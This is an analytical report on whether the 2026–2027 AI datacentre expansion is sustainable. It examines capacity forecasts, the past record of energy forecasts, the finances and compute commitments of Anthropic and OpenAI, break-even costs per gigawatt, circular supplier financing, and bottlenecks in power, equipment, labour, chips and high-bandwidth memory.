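Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) report in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* that ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, was assessing more than 410 gigawatts of requests from large users in April 2026, nearly five times its grid's record demand. Data centres accounted for over 87 percent of those requests. The SemiAnalysis team classed 311 gigawatts as "phantom" demand, leaving roughly 46 gigawatts of data-centre requests that it takes seriously. That is still more than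 half of the state's peak demand and somewhat above ERCOT's own forecast of 33 gigawatts by 2031. Across the United States, the queues grew from over 500 gigawatts in December 2025 to over 1,000 by June 2026.

A Texas law, Senate Bill 6, gave some idea of how many applicants were serious. It requires them to prove control of a site, pay at least $100,000 for a study, disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state and accept power cuts when the grid is short. Speculative filings then began to slow. The fee is less than a thousandth of one percent of the $11.3 billion that a one-gigawatt building would cost, excluding chips, at JLL's average for 2026. Proving control of land costs more than the fee, but any company about to build would need the land anyway.

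Inflated requests can also help cause a real shortage. *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026) models an investor deciding how fast to build power plants when nobody knows how many data centres will arrive. New plants lower the price of electricity, including the price the investor's existing plants receive. In the model, this lost revenue and the uncertainty about demand can lead the investor to build too slowly to keep prices stable, even as demand rises.

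### How much will open in 2027?

Forecasters disagree most sharply about 2027, which is close enough that much of the evidence is visible in satellite images. SemiAnalysis had forecast that the world would add 43 gigawatts that year. On the *All-In* podcast, Brad Gerstner of the investment firm Altimeter called this too aggressive and guessed about 25, describing the figure as a hunch. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues replied in October 2026 with a forecast of more than 50 gigawatts.

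Their main evidence is 40 campuses, all at an advanced stage of construction, with over 24 gigawatts due in 2027. Most are more than half finished and already have their outdoor cooling and electrical equipment. Several hundred smaller sites are also well advanced, and the total under construction is 60 gigawatts. Gerstner's forecast of 25 gigawatts would therefore be right only if the largest campuses were long delayed or almost nothing opened elsewhere. But even if all 40 campuses open on time, reaching the forecast of 50 would require about 26 of the other 36 gigawatts under construction to open in 2027 too, unless builders can start and finish more sites before the year ends.

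SemiAnalysis' own case studies include a site that fell behind schedule. In March 2025 the developer of a New Jersey data centre for Nebius, which rents out AI chips, planned to have 100 megawatts ready by the end of the year. The building went up very quickly, but installing the equipment took longer, and by mid-December only about 25 megawatts had power. The 40 campuses are mostly past that stage, so long delays there are less likely, but the smaller sites could easily be delayed in the same way.

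The post also cites leases, which are better evidence than announcements because the tenant has to pay. The subtitle gives $1.3 trillion of lease contracts signed so far in 2026, but the text gives slightly under $1 trillion of leases that tenants cannot cancel. The larger figure may include leases that tenants can still cancel, but Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues do not explain the difference. Either sum would support a large expansion, though much of the leased capacity could open in 2028 or later.

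Chip sales provide a rough check on the forecasts that does not rely on construction data. If additions to the world's AI compute reach 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and grow 2.5-fold again in 2027, buyers will add about 83 million that year. Those chips would need 68 gigawatts of IT power at the GB200's efficiency, or 38 gigawatts if newer chips do 80 percent more computing per watt. Both figures are well above Gerstner's 25 gigawatts, but owners may not be able to switch on every chip they buy. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk warns 15GW of 2027 AI compute will sit idle* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Musk cited a "consensus estimate" that about 15 gigawatts of the AI compute made in 2027 would have to wait until after that year to be switched on. Subtracting this leaves 23 to 53 gigawatts in use, a range that includes both forecasts.

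Musk gave no source for the estimate, and SemiAnalysis expects the opposite problem, that chips and memory will be scarcer than buildings in 2027 or 2028. The construction evidence suggests 25 gigawatts is too low, and that more than 50 is possible only if delays are small. Both sides have a commercial interest, because Gerstner is an investor and SemiAnalysis sells the database behind its forecast.

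SemiAnalysis also points out that its forecast for hyperscalers' own North American sites at the end of 2026 changed by only about 1 percent in six months, and its forecast for rented sites by less than 5 percent. These small changes show that the forecast is stable, but they don't yet show that it is accurate. For example, SemiAnalysis predicted that the chip-rental company CoreWeave would have 1.7 gigawatts running by the end of 2026, which matched the company's own guidance rather than a final result.

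### How well have past forecasts done?

The best-known failed forecast dates from the dot-com boom. In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in *Forbes* that the internet already used about 8 percent of US electricity, and that the digital economy could be using half of the grid's power within a decade. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at the Berkeley laboratory found that the estimate of the internet's consumption was about eight times too high. In 2024, US data centres used 4.7 percent of the country's electricity.

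Overestimates continued even after better data became available. In 2007 the US Environmental Protection Agency projected that, if trends continued, the country's data centres would use more than 100 TWh by 2011. Around 2017 they used only 60 to 80 TWh, according to estimates collected by Smith and colleagues. Mytton reviewed 258 estimates of data-centre energy use published between 2007 and 2021 and found only two reliable sources among them.

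Mytton attributes the slow growth of the 2010s to companies moving their computing from inefficient server rooms to large cloud data centres, where each machine did more work and cooling took less power. That move was the largest single reason the old forecasts failed, and it is mostly over. AI developers cannot repeat the gain because they already use such data centres, though better chips and software can still cut the energy per task.

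The newer forecasts of data-centre electricity use have held up well so far. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, from April 2025, projected 945 TWh for 2030, and a year later the agency had changed this figure by only 5 TWh. Consumption grew 17 percent in 2025, which also matched the IEA's projection. US consumption in 2024 was at the low end of the Berkeley laboratory's forecast range, and the laboratory's latest estimate for 2028, 464 TWh, is near the middle of its earlier range for that year.

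Forecasts of capacity have risen much more. BloombergNEF raised its forecast by 52 percent, and SemiAnalysis raised its 2027 figure by at least 7 gigawatts. If 50 gigawatts of new IT capacity opened that year and eventually drew half its maximum on average, it would use about 219 TWh a year, nearly half the increase the IEA expects over five years. Unless the new sites fill very slowly, either SemiAnalysis has overestimated construction or the IEA will have to raise its forecast.

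Forecasts of AI itself have mostly been too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with events. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion of combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually fast progress, gave the largest AI company annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. However, Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading developers by the end of the year may prove too high, and most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or economic growth by now.

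Todd scored predictions about what AI could do and what it would earn, not forecasts of data-centre capacity. The results suggest that demand forecasts from early 2025, such as McKinsey's, are more likely to be too low than too high. They are weaker evidence about how much power data centres will need, because that also depends on efficiency. Huber and Mills, for example, correctly predicted that internet use would soar, but their electricity forecast was wrong.

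## Will the revenue pay for the expansion?

Forecasters underestimated spending on AI data centres as well as AI revenue. The Next Web (2026) reports that Wall Street's forecast for AI capital spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion by July. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives the hyperscalers' total capital spending as $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026, and shows analysts expecting $1.1 to $1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, forecast much more in an August 2026 interview, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, putting capital spending at a little over $1 trillion in 2026 and above $2 trillion in 2028.

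### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn and owe

Much of this money will be recovered only if AI developers can pay their rent for computing capacity. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) tracks the two largest developers by run rate, which is recent revenue extrapolated to a full year. OpenAI's run rate rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later. Anthropic's rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to a reported $65 billion by the end of July 2026. These figures somewhat overstate Anthropic's revenue relative to OpenAI's, because when customers buy through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the whole payment as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

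Anthropic has published audited and unaudited accounts in preparation for selling shares to the public, so its finances are the easiest to examine.

| Anthropic, $ billion | Q3 2025 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.4 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Compute and infrastructure | about 2 | 5.6 | nearly 10 |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | 0.7 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Operating result | loss | +0.97 | –0.57 |

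MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that the second quarter was Anthropic's only profitable one out of seven. The company blames its third-quarter loss on $5 billion of compute rented at short notice and $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Nolan's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that short-term compute costs the company significantly more than compute under its multi-year contracts. Excluding stock-based pay and the donation charges, Anthropic's operating margin was 15 percent, down from 19 percent a quarter earlier.

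OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025. If that spending triples in 2026, in line with Epoch AI's growth estimate, it will reach about $49 billion, more than OpenAI's revenue run rate in July. Dylan Patel reported that people in the industry believed OpenAI might turn a profit in the third quarter, but that would take either much higher revenue or slower growth in compute spending.

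Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to spend far more than they now earn. By the end of September 2026, Anthropic had committed $895.4 billion, mostly for compute and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) lists an estimated $150 to $175 billion of compute payments outside that total. OpenAI forecasts about $750 billion of compute spending through 2030, according to Parekh's *Anthropic's $517B vs OpenAI's $750B Compute Race* (2026).

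The payment schedule makes Anthropic's $895.4 billion total less alarming. The company owes $69.8 billion by September 2027, about the same as its current annualised revenue, and had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. Payments then average about $116 billion a year until the end of 2030. If Anthropic meets its projected 2028 revenue of $190 to $200 billion, a payment of that size would be about 60 percent of revenue, the same share it spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026. Estimated payments not included in the total would raise that share. About half of the total falls due after 2030.

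### The break-even for one gigawatt

How much revenue does a gigawatt of IT capacity have to earn? The yearly payment that recovers an upfront cost P over n years at interest rate r is

payment = P × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a study of how Anthropic's data centres are financed, supplies most of the figures for estimating the cost of a gigawatt of capacity. Lenders committed $34.5 billion for slightly more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems, and $15.2 billion for buildings with 1.43 gigawatts of IT capacity, or $10.6 billion per gigawatt. Rounded up, each gigawatt costs $35 billion for chips and $11 billion for the building and its power equipment. The total of $46 billion is a little below the figure of up to $50 billion that The Information attributes to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

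The loans in the study carry interest rates of 5.75 to 8.5 percent, apart from a small portion priced at one percentage point above US government debt. The calculation below uses 7 percent and spreads the cost of the building over 15 years. It assumes that the computers run constantly at full load, that cooling and losses add 35 percent to their electricity use, and that electricity costs $85 per megawatt-hour, including delivery. It also allows 3 percent of the upfront cost each year for staff, repairs, insurance and other running costs, which is a guess.

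| $ billion a year | Chips last 3 years | 5 years | 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 13.3 | 8.5 | 7.3 |
| Building and power equipment | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Electricity | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Other running costs | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Revenue needed | 16.9 | 12.1 | 10.9 |

Market rents are close to the five-year figure. Dylan Patel puts the usual cost of compute at $10 to $15 billion per gigawatt. An analyst quoted in *Anthropic's Mega Data Center Sprint ahead of its Mega-AI IPO* (Parekh, 2026) says Anthropic might pay about $200 million a month for 245 megawatts in Louisiana. That works out to about $9.8 billion a year per gigawatt.

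Changing one assumption at a time in the five-year case gives these results.

| Change | Revenue needed, $ billion a year |
|---|---|
| Chips last 3 years | 16.9 |
| Customers rent only three-quarters of the capacity | 15.8 per gigawatt rented |
| Upfront cost is $50 billion | 13.2 |
| Electricity costs twice as much | 13.1 |
| Interest is 8.5 percent | 12.6 |
| Interest is 5.75 percent | 11.8 |
| Chips last 6 years | 10.9 |

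Chip life affects costs more than any other factor, and shortening it raises them far more than lengthening it lowers them. Doubling the price of electricity adds only $1 billion, so developers will pay a lot to get power sooner.

### What a gigawatt earns at Anthropic

Parekh cites a projection by the newsletter Measured AI that Anthropic's capacity will rise from 1.4 gigawatts in 2025 to 5 gigawatts in 2026. If those are year-end figures and capacity grew at a constant percentage rate, the company had about 3.1 gigawatts in the middle of the third quarter. Its revenue of $68 billion a year then comes to about $22 billion per gigawatt. Revenue per gigawatt would be under $14 billion if all 5 gigawatts were already running, but Anthropic's compute bill fits the lower capacity better. The company was paying nearly $40 billion a year for compute, or $13 billion per gigawatt at 3.1 gigawatts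 and $8 billion at 5.

Some estimates are much higher. Dylan Patel says Anthropic's revenue has reached $50 billion per gigawatt. Investors and analysts cited by Parekh think the Louisiana site could bring in $1.3 billion a month, equivalent to $64 billion a year per gigawatt. But the Louisiana estimate assumes every chip serves customers. Anthropic projected that its 2026 training costs would be more than twice its inference costs, so less than a third of its compute spending would earn revenue directly. A third of $64 billion is about $21 billion, close to the company-wide estimate.

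Anthropic's revenue of $22 billion a year per gigawatt covers the $12.1 billion annual cost of that capacity. Staff and other expenses, excluding the donation charges, came to about $5.5 billion in the third quarter, or $7 billion a year per gigawatt. Including these expenses, the company is profitable if chips last five years, because it breaks even at about $19 billion, but it loses money if they last three, because the break-even rises to about $24 billion.

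The share of compute that serves customers could change the result even more than chip life could. A developer that moved half its research chips to inference would roughly double its revenue per gigawatt, if it could find enough customers. But its models would risk falling behind its competitors', so this is more an emergency option than a source of steady profit.

### Can revenue keep growing?

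The optimists' best evidence is how fast revenue has grown. You and Bye calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue run rate tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. They know of hardly any technology company that kept growing by more than 100 percent a year once its revenue passed $1 billion.

You and Bye also explain why this growth might stop. Coding agents became good enough for wide use around the end of 2025, which may have caused a single burst of growth, as ChatGPT did in 2023. After that burst, OpenAI's growth slowed from more than tenfold a year to threefold. Anthropic's revenue grew 144 percent in the second quarter of 2026 and 47 percent in the third. Still, 47 percent a quarter is equivalent to 4.7-fold growth a year. Even if models stopped improving, more people would probably adopt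 the existing ones for a while.

Optimists also point out that customers are using all the available capacity. In April 2026 Axios' *AI's compute wars* reported that even record spending was not buying enough compute to meet demand, and Anthropic's willingness to pay extra for short-term compute suggests this was still true in the autumn. But today's shortage is a poor guide to prices once the new sites open. Price cuts and discounts had already reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while its own compute payments are fixed for years.

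### How long do chips earn their keep?

H100s sold in 2023 still work, and renting one cost about 30 percent more in May 2026 than in January. Electricity for an H100, including its share of the server and cooling, costs about 17 cents an hour at the price assumed above. Rents have been roughly $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, so an owner has good reason to keep the chip running long after three years. *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, a summary of an interview with Dylan Patel, adds that better software can make an H100 more valuable with age by increasing its useful output per hour.

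Sceptics reply that a chip can work perfectly and still not repay its cost. *AI Capex Arms Race*, written when AI revenue was much lower, argues that falling inference costs may make existing chips uneconomic sooner than their owners assume in their accounts. The performance per dollar of new chips rises by about 35 percent a year. If rents fell to match, by about 26 percent a year, a gigawatt of capacity with a five-year chip life would have to earn about $19.5 billion in its first year to break even. With a three-year chip life and constant rent, it would have to earn $16.9 billion a year. If buildings or power are scarce, an owner may also replace a working H100 with newer chips that do more computing per watt.

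The rising rents of 2026 show that old chips can stay profitable while demand exceeds supply. The expansion is meant to end that shortage, so those rents don't show that it is safe to assume chips will stay profitable for five or six years. A fixed five-year lease protects the chips' owner if rents fall, but the developer then keeps paying the old price while its competitors rent newer chips for less.

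### Suppliers that fund their customers

Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic, rent computing capacity to it and buy its products. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) lists a further $42 billion from the chip designer Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon as potential financing for Anthropic's infrastructure. Critics call this circular financing. If a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer, and the developer spends it renting the cloud company's servers, the cloud company reports $10 billion of sales even though no outside customer has bought anything. Investors may mistake those sales for outside demand and pay for more servers.

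The criticism that AI funding is circular applies better to OpenAI than to Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, so the money has mostly not circulated yet. Its business also generated $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of 2026, so customers were covering the compute bills. OpenAI's likely compute bill is larger than its revenue, so investors must be paying for some of it.

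Supplier support still matters because, if Anthropic's revenue falls, the same few suppliers would lose a tenant, the value of their investment and, in some cases, money they had guaranteed to lenders.

### Spending above cash flow

The hyperscalers could once pay for data centres from the cash their businesses generated. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was growing about 70 percent a year and operating cash flow about 23 percent. If those trends continued, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle had already passed that point and Amazon was passing it, but Microsoft would not reach it until 2028. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, had fallen in a year from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion.

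This argument against building is weaker than it looks. All five companies were still profitable, and growing businesses often borrow to build. Epoch AI's projection extends past trends and does not estimate how much cash the new data centres will bring in. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bad News for NVIDIA, Amazon, and Microsoft* (2026) notes that Microsoft's AI business had reached $37 billion a year, up 123 percent, and that such growth could postpone or prevent the crossing. But profits look better today than they will later, because accountants spread the cost of a chip over its expected life. If the hyperscalers' $777 billion of capital spending in 2026 all went on equipment that lasted six years, it would reduce future profits by $130 billion a year.

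Companies that cannot fund their expansion from cash flow have to raise money. Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling new shares, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*, and others have sold bonds. In its August study, Epoch AI asked whether lenders would also fund AI developers' much riskier expansion. Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion, and investors had since provided or committed nearly all of the $50 billion as debt.

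To finance the chips, a company set up for the purpose borrows from investors, buys Google's TPU racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. It uses Anthropic's payments to repay the loans. If the payments stop, the investors can recover money from the racks, and Broadcom, which profits from TPU sales, covers most of the remaining loss. The investors release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so they never lend far ahead of the equipment that secures the debt.

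| Loan | Amount | Interest | If Anthropic stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US government debt | Repaid first, with Broadcom's support |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Repaid first, with Broadcom's support |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | Repaid last, without support |

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth in frontier compute. The evidence supports that conclusion for 2026, but it does not show that lenders trust Anthropic's future revenue. Broadcom supports all but 13 percent of the chip debt, and the lenders of that 13 percent demanded interest 2.75 percentage points higher than the A2 lenders did. The loans for the buildings also rely on Google, which covers part of the loss if Fluidstack, which rents the buildings for Anthropic, stops paying. The arrangement could therefore grow only as far as lenders accept the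 suppliers' guarantees. Broadcom and its partners want to expand it to more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. At $35 billion per gigawatt, the chips alone would cost more than $700 billion.

On 26 November 2026 the Bank of England warned in its *Financial Stability Report* that AI financing was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", making trouble in one part of the financial system more likely to spread to others. Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) gives the Bank's figures. Hyperscalers will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. Their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments, such as leases and guarantees, exceed $4 trillion.

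The Bank worries that lower expectations of AI revenue could strain many borrowers at once, and that investors with losses on AI shares might sell government bonds to raise cash. It does not predict a crash. It acknowledges that AI investment has supported global growth, and it found limited spillovers from recent swings in share prices, including a week in November when companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion of market value. The Bank also thinks demand for AI financing may be pushing up interest rates worldwide. Higher rates barely change the break-even above, but they would hurt borrowers who have to refinance short-term loans before their sites earn anything.

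### A good bet for one company and for all of them

A single developer can be right to build even when the industry is building too much. Suppose two developers each earn $20 billion a year, and either can take $15 billion of revenue from the other by adding a gigawatt that costs $12 billion a year. Each gains $3 billion if it builds alone and loses $15 billion if only its competitor builds. If both build and the market does not grow, each still earns $20 billion but pays $12 billion more. Anthropic's revenue of $22 billion per gigawatt is therefore poor evidence of how much revenue the next 50 gigawatts would add, since some of it came from customers who would otherwise have paid OpenAI.

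In the five-year case, every dollar of upfront cost requires about 26 cents of revenue a year. By Vanguard's figures, hyperscalers' capital spending from 2025 to 2028 will total about $3.5 trillion, which would require about $920 billion of revenue a year. Covering developers' other costs as well would raise that to about $1.6 trillion a year, assuming Anthropic's third-quarter ratio of compute spending to revenue. The whole generative AI market was approaching $200 billion a year in August 2026, according to an Exponential View estimate cited by You and Bye. Revenue would have to grow 1.7-fold a year to reach $920 billion by mid-2029, or about 2.1-fold a year to reach $1.6 trillion.

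That is well below the growth of 2025 and 2026, but few industries of this size have sustained it. Some of the spending also supports advertising, search and ordinary cloud services, whose revenue is not included in the $200 billion, so the true requirement is lower. But the spending figure leaves out companies such as CoreWeave that build AI data centres but aren't hyperscalers. If chips last only three years, the $920 billion rises to nearly $1.3 trillion.

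Companies also have to guess at future demand before they know how fast they will grow. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's CFO Reveals the Compute Gamble That Could Sink Any AI Company* (2026), warns that small changes in monthly growth lead to very different outcomes one or two years later. Revenue that grows 10 percent a month rises 5.6-fold in 18 months, while at 15 percent a month it rises 12.4-fold. A developer that ordered capacity for the higher rate and got the lower one would have more than twice what it needed. Competitors would probably rent the surplus if only that developer had overestimated its growth, but not if they had all made the same mistake.

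### Who loses if the industry overbuilds?

If revenue fell short, the developers' shareholders would lose first, because the developers owe rent whether or not customers arrive. The owners of the capacity would lose next. Global Data Center Hub (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* that Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 but had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Other companies hold the leased assets on their balance sheets. Some of Anthropic's power contracts last 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases. SpaceX carries more of the risk in its May deal with Anthropic, worth up to $45 billion, because either side can cancel on 90 days' notice.

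The contracts for the TPU racks determine who would lose money if Anthropic stopped paying. Suppose that happened when the whole $34.5 billion was outstanding, and the racks sold for $14 billion. The A1 and A2 lenders would receive that money and the other $16 billion they were owed from Broadcom, while the B lenders would lose all $4.5 billion. If the racks were worthless, Broadcom would pay its reported maximum of $29 billion and the A lenders would lose $1 billion. Worthless racks are more plausible in an industry-wide slump than after the failure of one developer, because a glut would push resale prices down just when many owners needed to sell. Electricity customers could also end up paying for power lines that data centres no longer need.

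People often compare such a slump with the telecoms bust of 2000 to 2002. In the late 1990s, telephone and internet carriers borrowed heavily to lay tens of millions of miles of optical fibre. Many of them believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, when it was doubling about once a year. New equipment also let each fibre carry many times more data, so most of the fibre stayed unused. Lucent and Nortel had lent carriers money to buy their equipment and took heavy losses when those carriers failed. Global Crossing and WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002.

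The financing is similar enough to the telecoms boom's to worry about, especially where suppliers finance their own customers. Efficiency gains could also turn an apparent shortage of compute into a surplus, as they did with fibre. But the telecoms carriers built far ahead of traffic, while AI developers in 2026 are paying extra for capacity that they use immediately. Unlike the failed carriers, the largest AI builders also have profitable businesses, although many newer data-centre developers do not.

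A glut of chips would leave less of lasting value than a glut of fibre did. Fibre can stay useful for decades, and buyers who got it cheaply after the bust used it when internet traffic eventually grew. In the break-even example, chips make up about three-quarters of the upfront cost and would lose most of their value within five or six years. The remaining $11 billion per gigawatt pays for buildings, cooling and electrical equipment that a later owner could reuse with new chips. In the meantime, cheap compute would help researchers and small companies at the original investors' expense.

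## What limits how fast data centres can be built?

The pace of construction in 2026 depended on power, equipment, workers, permits, chips and memory, because money was not the immediate limit. A data centre needs all six at once, so the scarcest one sets the usable capacity. Suppose that in one year chipmakers deliver chips that need 50 gigawatts, but builders finish powered buildings for only 40. Then 40 gigawatts of chips run and the rest sit in storage, so making more chips would not increase usable capacity. If builders finish 60 gigawatts instead, all the chips run and 10 gigawatts of buildings stand empty, so faster grid connections would not help.

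Idle chips cost far more than idle buildings. In the five-year break-even example for one gigawatt, a month's wait wastes about $700 million if the chips are ready before the building, and $100 million if the building is ready before the chips. Developers therefore have good reason to secure power early, even at several times the usual price.

### Grid connections

Before a large site can connect to the grid, the utility has to study the effects and often has to build new lines and substations. Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026), in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, assume waits of 2.5 to 5 years depending on the state. Knuhtsen and colleagues report 7 to 10 years in several metropolitan areas. According to Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026), a data centre typically takes 18 to 24 months to build once the developer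 has permits, so the building is often ready before its grid connection.

Business Report's *The US data center boom isn't dying* puts proposed US projects still seeking power at roughly 600 gigawatts, compared with 183 gigawatts with signed utility agreements. Many of the 600 are speculative or duplicate requests, so the total is a poor measure of the shortage. Developers' willingness to pay for power is better evidence. Meta is paying for the construction and operation of a dedicated power plant. In March, Michigan regulators approved nearly 1.4 gigawatts of battery storage to help power an Oracle data centre (S&P Global, 2026). Other developers buy or lease land that already has a power connection.

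### Turbines and transformers

A developer can avoid the queue by generating its own power, usually from gas, but then has to wait for turbines. Newkirk and colleagues cite waiting lists of four to seven years. Deloitte reports that gas plants without equipment contracts are unlikely to be available until the 2030s. Latitude Media's *BNEF nearly doubled its forecast for US data center power demand* reports that BloombergNEF had counted 124 gigawatts of announced on-site gas capacity by July 2026. Only a small share was under construction, and most developers had not named an equipment supplier. Some developers avoid this wait by renting turbines or installing fuel cells, but the stock of rental turbines is limited.

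Long waits for transformers, which change the voltage of the supply, delay both grid-connected and self-powered sites. Business Report gives an average lead time of more than three years for the type that connects a generator. A single part can delay a whole transformer. Knuhtsen and colleagues report quoted lead times of three to five years for one kind of bushing, an insulated part that large transformers need. Factory expansion is also slow, and Hitachi Energy does not expect to open a plant it announced in September 2025 until 2028.

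Large buyers order transformers and switchgear well before construction starts. Buyers of on-site power systems commonly pay 10 to 15 percent up front to hold a place in the queue. These deposits mainly affect who gets the equipment, favouring companies with plenty of cash. Buying from Chinese manufacturers does add to the supply, and Knuhtsen and colleagues say US companies increasingly do this without advertising it.

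### Workers and local consent

Goldman Sachs names labour and supply-chain shortages as the most common causes of delay. Electricians are especially hard to replace, since a US apprenticeship takes four to five years. Builders in Abilene have paid inflated wages and housed workers on site. They also increasingly order factory-built sections of data centres, which reduces the skilled work needed on site and the number of deliveries that can go wrong.

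Delays caused by local opposition have no standard length. A Gallup poll cited by Business Report found that 71 percent of Americans would oppose an AI data centre in their area. *AI's bottleneck has shifted from chips to infrastructure* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the developer QTS cancelled its large Digital Gateway project in Virginia. Developers often withdraw a proposal before a public vote and try again where there is less opposition, so large developers hold land in several places. Some also pay for local infrastructure. Microsoft spent $31 million on a water-reuse plant in Quincy, Washington, and leases it to the city for $10 a year.

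Oracle's planned campus in New Mexico shows how solving one problem can expose the next. The original plan included two gas-fired power systems, each with projected emissions just under the limit that triggers a stricter permit. State officials found that the systems could emit far more than the limit, and received about 7,155 public comments. In April 2026 Oracle withdrew the turbine applications and applied to use cleaner fuel cells instead. The fuel cells still needed gas from a new pipeline, but the state refused to let it cross state land, and in May the federal energy regulator opened a full review. Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver the site in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues don't expect it to have power until 2029.

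### Advanced chips and packaging

An AI chip contains logic, which does the arithmetic, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stores data close to the logic. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the logic and joins it to the memory, a step called advanced packaging. Epoch AI estimates that logic production starts about 16 weeks before a finished chip ships, and packaging starts about 8 weeks before. Upgrading a factory to add capacity takes about two years, and building a new one takes four to five.

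Packaging was the main limit in late 2024 and early 2025, but TSMC has since expanded its packaging capacity quickly. TechSoda's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity* cites TrendForce's projection that the gap between packaging supply and demand would narrow from about 20 percent in early 2026 to 10 percent by the end of the year. Chip designers can also send some packaging work to other firms, such as Amkor and Intel.

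Logic chips have become scarcer as Nvidia, Google and Amazon have moved to TSMC's 3-nanometre process at about the same time. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026), in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, estimate that AI will take just under 60 percent of that process's output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027. They expected TSMC to run its 3-nanometre lines above nominal capacity in the second half of 2026. A shortage of cleanroom space, the dust-free factory floor where chips are made, limits how many machines TSMC can add, and Chiam and colleagues expect the company to fall short of demand for two years.

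AI companies can outbid phone makers for some of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers. If phone makers gave up a quarter of theirs in 2026, TSMC could make about 1.5 million more TPUv7s, equivalent to about 3.5 million H100s, or a tenth of the computing capacity expected to be added that year. By 2027 there will be much less phone production left to displace.

### High-bandwidth memory

Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on a large scale, and all three had sold most of their 2026 supply in advance, according to The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that the four largest US designers of AI chips bought nearly all the HBM made in the second half of 2025. Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Demand for HBM grows faster than the number of chips because newer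 chips carry more memory. Nvidia's B300, for example, has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the H200. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and the machines for them.

Memory makers could produce more HBM by diverting production from phones and laptops, but the gain would be limited. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25 percent fall in consumer device shipments would free memory equal to nearly 80 percent of 2026 HBM demand, measured in bits. But HBM needs about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary memory, so the freed wafers would supply only about 27 percent. Their main forecast is a smaller fall in shipments, of 10 to 15 percent, and they think memory makers have already planned for it. Memory makers also have less reason to switch because ordinary memory had become about as profitable as HBM by early 2026, so buyers would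 probably have to pay more to get additional HBM.

### Which input is scarcest?

Rising rental prices for AI chips don't show whether chips or buildings are the main limit, because a shortage of either makes working chips scarce. If buildings were the main limit, chips would pile up in storage, whereas a chip shortage would leave finished halls empty and memory makers with long waiting lists, which they have now.

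High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is probably the scarcest input worldwide in late 2026, with advanced logic chips close behind. In May, *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, called chip production a binding constraint. In November, Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reported that demand still exceeded supply. But many US projects are waiting for power.

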